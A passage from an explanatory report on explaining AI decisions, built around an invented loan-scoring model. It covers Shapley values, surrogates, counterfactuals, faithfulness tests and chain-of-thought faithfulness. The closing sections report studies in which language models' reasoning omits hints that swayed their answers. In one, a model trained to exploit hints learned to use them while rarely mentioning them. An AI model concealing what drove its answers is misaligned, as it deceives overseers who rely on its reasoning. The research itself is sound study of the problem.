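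The method also treats features as if they could change independently. If "high debt" in the invented model means a high ratio of debt to income, a pay rise could remove both problems and raise the applicant's score to 650. A program that changed only her income would report a score of 610, implying that earning more would not get her the loan. Wachter and colleagues defend the simplification because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and because it suits a search for errors in the data, where one entry can be wrong while the others are right. They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals instead of only the closest.

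A bank might want a method that always identifies a change that would get an applicant a better decision, and that also gives similar applicants similar explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some models, no method that scores each feature's influence can do both. For such a model, two almost identical applicants may receive quite different advice even though the bank has made no mistake.

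### Surrogates and past cases

A global surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one across all applicants. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* describes versions that compress the original into a single decision tree or a set of rules. For the invented model, one rule reproduces every decision: refuse people with high debt who also have a low income or a missed payment. The rule omits the scores, but a consumer group would learn more from it than from a page of Shapley values.

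Surrogates are rarely this exact. The rule "refuse anyone with high debt" correctly predicts the decision for seven of the eight kinds of applicant, and so does "refuse anyone with two or more problems". Each rule is wrong about a different group, and the two give different impressions of what the bank penalises. ISO/IEC uses the term "behavioural accuracy" for how well an explanation predicts a system's decisions. A provider that publishes a surrogate should report this figure and say which people the surrogate gets wrong.

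A surrogate can closely match the original model's outputs and still use different features. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary American tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica imitated it with a model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. This distinction matters for explaining how the tool works, but a difference in outcomes between racial groups would still need investigating.

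Example-based explanations use particular cases instead of features. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) includes counterfactuals among them, along with "influential instances", the training records that most affected a model. The direct way to find these records is to delete some, retrain the model and see what changes. If the extra 20-point penalty disappeared when the software company removed the loans from one branch, the company would know where to look for bad data. Retraining is impractical for large datasets, so developers often use mathematical approximations. McDermid and colleagues consider the technique most useful during training, and it would mean little to the applicant.

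### Choosing a method

ISO/IEC TS 6254 classifies explainability methods by the needs they serve, the form of their explanations and their technical constraints. The following comparison applies some of its properties to the loan case.

| Method | Scope | Form | What the bank needs | Question it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readable model | local and global | structured | the model itself | How does the model score people? |
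| Shapley values | local, or global if averaged | numeric | a way to run the model, and a comparison group | What made my score lower than theirs? |
| LIME | local | numeric | a way to run the model | Which features matter for cases like this one? |
| Counterfactual | local | textual | a way to run the model | What would have got me the loan? |
| Global surrogate | global | structured | the model's outputs for many applicants | Roughly what rule does the model follow? |
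| Influential cases | local or global | example-based | the training records | Which past loans led to this penalty? |

The standard's list also includes the audience's expertise and the completeness and depth of the explanation. These can rule out a method even when its scope is right. A loan officer trained to read Shapley values might use them every day, while an applicant would need a sentence explaining each one. The technical constraints matter most to a bank that bought its model. ISO/IEC use the term "closed box" for a system when a program can obtain only its outputs. The bank can still test changes to the inputs if its contract allows enough queries, but it cannot look for influential cases without the provider's help.

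Experts disagree about which method suits which reader. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assigns counterfactuals to the affected person, SHAP to auditors and people who review individual decisions, and LIME to developers and reviewers. McDermid and colleagues suggest SHAP or a readable model for the affected person, and counterfactuals for expert users and accident investigators. The recommendations probably differ because they are meant for different purposes. McDermid and colleagues assume that the affected person wants to challenge the output, and knowing everything that counted against her helps her do that. Someone who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual. The bank's letter could give both explanations in two short paragraphs.

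Feature scores can also help a regulator compare models. McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict when intensive-care patients could come off a ventilator, and both were about 87% accurate. A method similar to SHAP showed that one gave almost no importance to age, gender or ethnicity, while the other gave more to age and gender. A regulator can use this difference to decide what to ask about, but McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first model was less biased, because removing such features from a model rarely removes the risk of bias.

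### A ranking against the AI Act

A bank might prefer a simple ranking of explainability methods by how well they meet its legal duties, and Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul published one in April 2026 in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They selected ten common methods from 30 surveys and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature. A legal expert on the team decided which properties each article of the Act requires. A required property counts in full, an optional one at 0.75 and a partial one at 0.5.

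The formula averages a method's ratings within each required group, then averages the group results to give a score from 0 to 1. It excludes methods of the wrong kind, such as purely global methods for Article 86, which concerns individual decisions. Under that article, SHAP gets 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for complexity, an average of 0.80.

| AI Act provision | First | Second | Third |
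| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 86, explanations to affected people | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13–14, instructions and human oversight | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

Anchors finds a short rule that is enough to determine the outcome, such as "high debt and a missed payment mean refusal, whatever the income". RuleSHAP extracts rules using Shapley values. A partial dependence plot shows how the average score changes as one feature varies.

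The ranking is less certain than its decimal scores make it look. Two methods missing from the results table tie with RuleSHAP for third place under Article 86 when scored with the study's formula. One of them, DiCE, produces counterfactuals, the kind of explanation that the EU's Court of Justice suggested could be enough under the GDPR. If DiCE's stability rating rose from 1 to 2, it would score 0.71 and move into second place. Sovrano and colleagues checked that the order holds when the legal weights change by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings, which are the most subjective part of the scoring.

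SHAP also ranks first partly because it received perfect ratings for including every feature that influences the output and no others. Those ratings imply little about advice, since a correct Shapley value can leave a person guessing about what to do, as in the credit-card example. None of the seven properties measures whether an explanation answers the recipient's question. The study also leaves out readable models used to make the decision, so a provider cannot learn from it whether it needed an explainability method at all. Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores do not prove compliance. The bank can best use the ranking to draw up a shortlist, then check the shortlisted methods against the questions people ask.

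### What no method can supply

All these methods work from a model, its inputs and its outputs, so they cannot supply facts that these do not contain. Mittelstadt separates questions about how a model works from questions about how people designed, tested and govern it. The applicant's Shapley values would be the same whether the bank built the score for consumer loans or borrowed it from a system for choosing tenants, and whether loan officers overrule one score in five or none. The bank has to consult its own policies and records to describe the system's purpose and how people use its output.

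Explainability methods also do not show where the data came from. If a clerk recorded a missed payment by mistake, the method will correctly report that the record lowered the applicant's score by 50 points, but not that the record is wrong. Comparing the lists of past loans might show which ones produced the penalty, but it cannot show who collected the data or whether the borrowers agreed. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019) treats the quality and provenance of data as part of explaining a system, and warns that an explanation may be necessary for accountability but not sufficient.

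The model's calculation does not show how a decision affects people, such as whether a refused applicant turned to a more expensive lender or lost a flat. To find out, the bank would have to ask her or study a sample of people like her.

An explainability method also cannot justify the model. It can show that a missed payment lowers a score by 50 points, but the applicant may want to know why one late bill should count for so much. McDermid and colleagues argue that the methods do not supply good reasons of this kind, and that the people who chose the data and trained the model have to give them. The software company might answer that borrowers who miss one payment default more often. Somebody at the bank should then be prepared to discuss whether that makes the penalty fair.

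### Readable models or explained ones

Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin sees little trade-off between accuracy and readability when the data consist of meaningful features, as they do in credit scoring. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because they exposed errors in the data that the team could correct. Rudin also reports that three rules using only age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of those inputs, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

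Rudin's other main argument is that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person cannot tell that it is wrong. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports and replies to further criticisms, including a finding that post-hoc methods gave reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

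This argument is strong against surrogates, which are meant to stand in for the whole model, but weaker against narrower statements. "With low debt you would have scored 620" is exactly true of the invented model, although it doesn't describe the whole model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that local explanations are a different tool from a global account, and that people should test them and set limits on their use. It points out that human experts also give imperfect explanations after the fact, which nobody proposes to do without. A bank need not take explanations on trust, because it can test whether they match the model.

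According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a decade of comparisons in credit scoring shows that combinations of many decision trees are more accurate than logistic regression by a margin that is "material but not overwhelming". They also beat neural networks on typical credit data. Readable models are therefore somewhat less accurate than the best alternatives, but there is little reason to use the most opaque models. The lower accuracy harms some applicants. If a readable model misclassified 9% of people and an opaque one 8%, the readable model would make 100 more mistakes for every 10,000 applicants, and some of those would be refusals of people who would have repaid.

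McDermid and colleagues accept such trade-offs. They suggest that a powerful opaque model may be justified in a self-driving car, where a driver has no time to read an explanation and investigators can analyse an accident afterwards. A loan applicant, by contrast, has time to read an explanation and a legal right to one.

For credit scoring, Rudin's position therefore seems the better default, with room for exceptions. A provider that wants to sell an opaque model should also train the best readable model it can on the same data and disclose how much accuracy the bank would lose by using the readable one. The provider may have a commercial reason not to do this because, as Rudin notes, it is hard to charge for each use of a model that fits on a card. A simple model can also be kept secret. If the software company refuses to reveal the invented model's four penalties, the applicant can see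 no more of how it works than with a neural network.

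## Faithful: testing whether an explanation matches the model

Information about an AI system is faithful to the degree that it matches what the system does and how it does it. A bank can check much of this by changing an applicant's details, running the credit model again and comparing the result with what its letter to the applicant implies. Researchers have devised many tests of faithfulness, but an explanation can do well on one and badly on another, so whoever runs a test has to know what it measures.

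### Faithful, truthful, accurate and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who believes the explanation for a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

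A statement is truthful if it fits the facts of the world. "Accurate" usually describes the model and means that its predictions tend to come true. A faithful explanation of an inaccurate model describes how the model went wrong. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition that warns against confusing faithfulness with giving the correct reasons for an answer, which do not depend on any model. Three sentences that the bank might write to the loan applicant show how these properties come apart:

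| Sentence in the letter | What happened | Truthful | Plausible | Faithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Your debts are high for your income." | They are, but the model lowered her score for two changes of address | yes | yes | no |
| "Two changes of address lowered your score." | They did | yes | less so | yes |
| "A missed payment lowered your score." | The model subtracted points for a payment that a clerk had wrongly recorded as missed | no | yes | yes |

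In the last case, the bank should write that a *record* of a missed payment lowered her score. This explanation is truthful and faithful, and she can see from it what to dispute.

People cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. If the bank asks its loan officers whether the explanations look right, it measures plausibility. Even if the officers made better decisions with the explanations, that would be weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that explains its answers by highlighting random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this program because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking explanations, yet the highlighting would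 have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

### Figures can be unfaithful too

The qualifier covers all disclosed information, including statistics. The manual's error rate of 8%, or 92% of past borrowers judged correctly, averages 26% for recent movers, who were one in ten, and 6% for everyone else. Now suppose that the bank is in a university town, where four applicants in ten have recently moved. If the model does as badly on them as on the movers in the test, its error rate at this bank will be

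0.4 × 26% + 0.6 × 6% = 14%

The 92% figure is still accurate for the test, but the system is right only 86% of the time as this bank uses it. Past borrowers are also people a lender accepted, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the model is wrong about people it would refuse.

The bank can find this fault without an explainability method by comparing the people in the test with its own applicants, recalculating the figure, and later checking it against repayment records. Claims about people need a different kind of check. If the bank writes that a loan officer reviews every refusal, somebody should look at how long the officers spend on each one and how often they change the result.

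### Comparing a surrogate with the model

A tester can run a surrogate and the model it imitates on the same applicants and count how often they reach the same decision. Suppose the software company publishes a surrogate for the invented loan model. The surrogate starts at 700 points and subtracts 30 for low income, 40 for high debt and 50 for a missed payment. It leaves out the extra 20 points that the model subtracts when low income and high debt occur together. Both the surrogate and the model approve anyone who scores at least 620.

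| Applicant's problems | Model | Surrogate | Same decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 700, approve | 700, approve | yes |
| low income | 670, approve | 670, approve | yes |
| high debt | 660, approve | 660, approve | yes |
| missed payment | 650, approve | 650, approve | yes |
| low income, missed payment | 620, approve | 620, approve | yes |
| low income, high debt | 610, refuse | 630, approve | no |
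| high debt, missed payment | 610, refuse | 610, refuse | yes |
| all three | 560, refuse | 580, refuse | yes |

The surrogate agrees with the model on seven of the eight profiles, or 87.5%. The agreement rate among real applicants depends on who applies. If 2% of them have a low income and high debt but no missed payment, agreement rises to 98%. But the model refuses everyone in that 2%, so if the bank refuses one applicant in five, the surrogate is wrong about one refusal in ten. A provider should report the agreement rate for refused applicants separately, since they are the people who will ask for explanations.

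The model and the surrogate both reject the applicant with all three problems, so a test on her current case would find no error. But she would score 630 on the surrogate without the missed payment, so a bank using it to advise her would say that clearing the payment is enough. The model would then score her at 610 and reject her again. Testers therefore need to check the surrogate on her case as it would be after she followed the advice, as well as on her current case.

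Sovrano and colleagues divide faithfulness into three properties. An explanation has no false positives if everything it lists influences the output, and no false negatives if it leaves out only what is irrelevant. It is complete if it covers the model's full rationale. The surrogate lists the three right features and no others, so it has no false positives or false negatives at the level of features, but it is incomplete because it omits how two of them combine.

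### Removing the inputs said to matter

If an explanation names high debt as the main reason for a refusal, a tester can replace the applicant's debt with a harmless value and see how much her score recovers. The tester can also do the reverse, keeping her debt and making everything else harmless, to see how much of the refusal debt accounts for alone. Researchers call these measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

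comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Here *x* is the applicant, R is the set of features the explanation names, and *s* is the strength of the case for refusal. In the loan model, *s* can be the points lost from 700, and the applicant has lost 140. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a low value for sufficiency.

| Main reason named | Points lost without it | Comprehensiveness | Points lost with it alone | Sufficiency |
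| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high debt | 80 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| missed payment | 90 | 50 | 50 | 90 |

Debt is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because removing it also removes the extra 20 points, but the missed payment is better by sufficiency, because it lowers the score more on its own.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three established tests: comprehensiveness, sufficiency, and a test of how well feature scores predict changes in the output. They rewrite eight tests in a common form, which specifies which altered inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In their view, the tests disagree because an explanation can be accurate only relative to a definite claim, and a list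 of features does not make a definite claim. "Debt is the main reason" could mean that the refusal depends on the debt, or that the debt alone would push the decision strongly towards refusal. The bank has to decide which it means before it can test the explanation.

Their main example comes from American credit law. A US lender that refuses an applicant must state its "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rules requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk by 4 units, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 units each to credit history and credit use, so a notice that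 lists two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the risk by 4 units, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone does not fix this. If a penalty applies when *either* of two problems is present, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so the method attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open, but they find support in the rules and in the notice's purpose for comparing the applicant with someone who barely qualified rather than with an excellent customer.

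The result of a removal test also depends on what replaces the removed value. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 explainability methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 images. They replaced the pixels each method marked as important with black, noise, averages or shuffled pixels, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They proved that this happens even for a model that only adds up weighted inputs. The reverse procedure, which starts from a blank image and restores the important pixels, gave more stable rankings. But 80% of its score came from images unlike anything in the training data, and a model's behaviour on such images is a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones. The same problem arises with a credit model if the tester sets an applicant's income to zero but leaves a large mortgage in place.

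Some researchers get round this by deleting the features from the training data and retraining the model. If accuracy hardly drops, the features supposedly mattered little. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods did no better than random at finding important features in the best-known version of this test. But the retrained model is a different model, which may have learned to get the same information from the remaining features. The bank cannot run the test anyway, because it doesn't have the training data.

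### Randomising the model's weights

A tester can scramble a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and then run the explainability method again. If the explanation stays much the same, it cannot have come from what the model learned. Picard and colleagues describe early tests of this kind, which involved scrambling the weights gradually or training a model on random labels. The tests showed that some methods for explaining image models gave results that depended only on the picture.

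For the loan model, the software company could replace the four penalties with random numbers. If its tool still ranked debt and the missed payment as the applicant's joint biggest problems, the company should stop using the tool. The test can rule out a method, but it can't show that an explanation is right. A faulty tool that reversed every effect, so that debt seemed to help, would also give new answers when the penalties changed. The test also requires access to the model's internals, so the provider has to run it.

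### Comparing methods with each other

Many practitioners run two or three explainability methods and trust the result if the methods agree. To study how often this works, Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One participant described an explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial.

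The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a set of 1,000 German loan applications with 20 features, and disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression. On images, however, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered. When the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of the answers people either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

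Later work on credit confirms part of this. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features across 100 explained cases but ranked them quite differently. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, came eleventh under SHAP. Either method could give a regulator a rough list of what the model uses, but an applicant whose letter has room for two reasons might get different reasons depending on the method.

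Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods compute the same quantity from the same starting point, and recommends checking this first. For example, LIME's −60 for debt among the applicant's nearest neighbours and the Shapley value of −50 are correct answers to different questions. *GRANITE* (2026) instead looks for regions of the data where methods agree. Among applicants with low debt, the extra 20 points never apply, so the model just adds up penalties and the methods have fewer ways to differ.

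Agreement between explainability methods is also limited evidence that an explanation is faithful. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement as a practical sign of a robust explanation and disagreement as a reason to investigate before acting. That is a reasonable way to decide where to look, but in the loan model LIME and the Shapley method can agree perfectly, and a reader could still wrongly conclude from both that clearing the missed payment would help as much as clearing the debt. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainability methods agree about them, which means a developer can adjust the level of agreement.

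### What the impossibility results rule out

Mathematicians have proved that some of these difficulties will not go away with better software. Bilodeau and colleagues express their theorem about SHAP and similar methods as a limit on two rates. Suppose somebody uses a feature's value to decide whether raising that feature would raise the applicant's score. Sensitivity is the rate at which the person recognises models where it would, and specificity the rate for models where it wouldn't, both in the worst case. For a sufficiently flexible class of models,

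specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 1. Any value the method might report is compatible with any behavior of the model near the applicant. This is because the value depends partly on how the model treats distant cases, such as the average customer, and these don't establish with certainty what a small change in her details would do.

To test whether this matters for models trained on real data, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and took 20 cases from each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared how the network's output changed with what the explanations implied. The near-random results for SHAP came from this experiment. Models that only add up weighted features are exempt, and the theorem doesn't apply to a model as small as the invented one. Even so, for one very simple family of curved models,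 the value had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly, which takes many runs. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, provided its output cannot jump too abruptly.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results to other methods. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases, beyond what the decision itself reveals. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size, and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function. Both become informative once the recipient knows that the model is simple enough, for instance a tree with few levels. In the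 loan case, an applicant who knew that the model only added up three penalties could work out everyone's score from her Shapley values. Without that knowledge, she could infer almost nothing about other applications, even her own next one.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete (ranking every feature) all at once. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings. Income and debt-to-income ratio are a typical correlated pair in lending data. Over 20 retrainings that differ only in their random starting point, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the ratio first the other half. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also examines models that make the same predictions but receive different SHAP explanations.

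Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the explanations of at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the order is unstable. This would suit a manual on how credit models of this type behave, but it is less suitable for the applicant's letter, because her refusal came from one model and the EU's Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure actually applied. Explanations that differ between models can each be faithful to their own model. However, the bank should not present income as the deeper cause of default when another training run would have ranked the debt ratio first.

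*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves a more general limit, that a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. It concludes that complete faithfulness is usually the one to give up. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued in 2020 that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn", since any explanation simpler than the model loses information, and that researchers should stop refuting methods one counterexample at a time. They wanted ways to judge whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or group of inputs. This standard is more useful for a bank, because a bank has to explain particular decisions and can test its explanations of them.

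### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes a document for reporting such tests to the person who receives the explanation. It starts from how people read a counterfactual explanation. A bank tells a 32-year-old applicant that she needs $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000, so she plans to save for two years. She assumes that $15,000 would also be enough, that being 34 by then won't matter, and perhaps that the same advice holds for people much like her. With a complicated model, all of these assumptions can be false even though the explanation is formally correct.

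An explanation card states which assumptions hold. In the proposal's example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, an applicant is advised to open a savings account with 100 marks. According to the card, the advice stays valid for any larger sum as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and housing and other loans make no difference. A new job or another dependant might change the result. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual without such a region of stability is uninformative, in the sense of their earlier paper, and becomes informative when a region is stated.

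A card for the applicant with all three problems could read:

> We refused your loan because you scored 560 and our minimum is 620. With low debt, you would have scored 620. Applicants with low debt currently qualify whatever their income and payment record. Clearing your missed payment alone would only have raised your score to 610. This advice may change if we change our model or our minimum score.

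Every sentence about the model in this card is one that the bank can check against the eight profiles.

The proposal's other example is a SHAP card for a doctor whose software predicts heart disease. A plot of SHAP values for similar patients can rise with age even though this patient's predicted risk would fall if only age increased, because other features change at the same time. The card adds a band that shows how much the prediction really changes. If the band is wide, the doctor knows not to read the plot as a forecast, but still has no usable explanation.

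Cards move work from the recipient to the provider, who has to explore the model around each case but can fill in the text automatically. Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could supply the cards under Article 13 of the AI Act and that deployers could use them to answer requests under Article 86. The researchers have not yet tested whether people understand the cards or draw fewer wrong conclusions from them. A stable region can also be so small that no real applicant could stay inside it, although the card would at least show this.

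### Whether policy should rely on post hoc explanations

In *Explainable AI Policy*, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) argue that it is time to challenge post hoc explanations. They write that policy makers often overlook whether an explanation comes from the model's own design or from a separate analysis afterwards, and should address which kind a high-risk use requires. They have a commercial interest in the answer because they run a company with its own technique for building explainable models. But the evidence since 2024 has mostly strengthened their case. Popular explanation methods can be uninformative about complex models, and practitioners have no settled way to choose between conflicting results. Günther and colleagues note that providers can also shape models and explanations so that the explanations look harmless.

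Models designed to be interpretable still need to be tested. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. For example, researchers had treated attention, the part of a language model that weights some words more than others, as a built-in explanation, but later studies questioned whether it was faithful. A short scorecard is much easier to verify because the whole model is on the page, but the bank would still have to confirm that its software uses the published card.

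A ban on post hoc explanations that still allowed opaque models would also leave some people worse off. The GDPR requires a bank that already uses such a model to give refused applicants an explanation, and under the ban the bank would have little to tell them. Yet the bank can confirm a statement like "With low debt you would have scored 620" by running the model once. None of the impossibility results applies to that statement, because they concern what people infer about cases that nobody has run.

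The better rule is to reject *untested* explanations. A regulator could require the provider to state what each type of explanation claims, which comparison it uses, and how often the claim held among refused applicants. Before sending the letter, the bank would run the model on any change the letter recommends. Feature rankings for complex models would rarely pass as advice under this rule, though developers could still use them to find errors. The rule would also give providers a practical reason to choose readable models, which cost far less to test.

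## Explanations from large language models

Suppose the bank also starts using a large language model to read the letters that applicants send with their forms and write the loan officer a paragraph on each, ending with a recommendation to lend or refuse. In her letter, the applicant gives her income and debts, apologises for a missed payment and mentions that she moved house twice last year. The model recommends refusal and gives her high debts as the reason. The officer agrees, and the applicant wants to know whether her debts really were the reason.

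### Why methods for named features transfer poorly

SHAP, LIME and similar methods start from a fixed list of features and explain a number, such as a credit score. A letter has no such list. If every word counted as a feature, a 300-word letter would have 2³⁰⁰ combinations to test, compared with eight for the invented scoring model. Deleting words also produces text that nobody would write, and it can reverse the meaning of what is left. Without "never", the sentence "I have never missed a payment" becomes "I have missed a payment". A method that scored words one at a time would correctly find that "never" had a large effect, but this would reveal little about how the model weighed the payment record.

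A language model can also word the same recommendation in thousands of ways, so the bank has to reduce the output to something countable, such as the final "lend" or "refuse", before it can apply these methods. The resulting explanation covers only that verdict, not the rest of the output, which may have described the applicant as "unsettled".

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) also point out that a tool built for one task has defined inputs, a measurable error rate and usually a body of research on similar tools. A general-purpose model has none of these when an organisation gives it a new task just by writing an instruction, and findings from one use carry over poorly to the next.

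The bank can still change the letter and run the model again. Language models often give different answers to the same text, so the bank needs many runs of each version. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 70 of 100 runs on the original letter, in 66 of 100 when the bank lowers the debts, and in 30 of 100 when it removes the sentence about moving house. That sentence then mattered much more than the debts, whatever the paragraph said. But the bank will find this out only if it thinks to test that sentence. It can get ideas for what to test from the model's chain of thought, the reasons the model gives when asked, and its internal activity.

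Access to this information depends on who is asking and on whether the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it.

| Information | Applicant | Bank | Auditor, if the developer agrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | only if the bank passes it on | often a summary; the full text from an open-weight model | full text |
| The model's answer when asked for its reasons | only if the bank lets her question the model | yes | yes |
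| Internal activity | no | only for an open-weight model | yes |
| Reruns with altered letters | rarely | yes | yes |

### The chain of thought

Reasoning models are language models trained to write at length before answering. In the loan case, this text, called a chain of thought, might list the applicant's debts, compare them with her income and mention her moves. Nothing guarantees that the model's recommendation depends on the chain of thought, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached that recommendation. The model generates the chain of thought in the same way as any other text.

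Customers of many commercial models see only a summary of the chain of thought. If the moves are missing from the summary, the bank can't tell whether they were also missing from the full chain of thought.

A model's final answer can omit even more than its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. The reverse happened in only 0.5%. A loan officer who reads only the final answer could therefore miss an influence that the bank would find in its logs. However, the study relied on keyword searches, which can show that a text mentions a hint but not that it presents the hint as a reason.

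Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by editing it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied substantially between tasks. With an open-weight model, the bank could change "her debts are 45% of her income" to "15%" in the reasoning and let the model finish. If the model still recommended refusal, the sentence about debts probably didn't determine the recommendation.

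Young also describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a program, which a computer then runs to get the answer. The program faithfully shows how the computer got from the translated question to the answer, although it doesn't show why the model wrote that program. This method would suit a calculation of what the applicant can afford to repay, but not a judgment about the tone of her apology.

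### The hint test

A hint test plants a known influence and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a tester asks a model 200 multiple-choice questions, then asks them again with a hint added to each, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C." In 80 cases, the model switches to the answer in the hint. In 20 of those 80, the chain of thought acknowledges that the hint played a part. The rate is

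20 / 80 = 25%

The denominator is 80 because only 80 answers changed. In the other 120 cases, the model had already chosen the suggested answer or did not follow the hint, so there was no change to explain. Dividing by all 200 questions would give 10% and count the model as unfaithful for not reporting influences that the test never found. Counting every mention of the hint would instead overstate faithfulness. If the reasoning also mentioned the hint in 60 of the 120 unchanged cases, perhaps to reject it, the result would be (20 + 60) / 200 = 40%.

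Even 80 may be too high, because some answers change from run to run anyway. If 16 of the 80 would have switched without the hint, and none of those 16 mentioned it, the rate is 20 / 64, or about 31%. Testers can estimate how many answers would switch anyway by asking the questions twice without a hint.

The rate also doesn't show how often hints change answers. A second model might change its answer on 160 questions and acknowledge the hint in 80 of them. It would score 50%, twice as high as the first model, but would fail to mention the hint in 80 changed answers, compared with the first model's 60. A developer that publishes a hint-test result should therefore give the number of changed answers as well as the percentage. A good result is also limited evidence about other influences. A model that acknowledges a professor's suggestion may still fail to mention that a postcode affected its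 answer, and a text that mentions a hint may be wrong about everything else.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so more detail was not a sign of faithfulness. In a related experiment, a model rewarded during training for answers that exploited hints learned to use them but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

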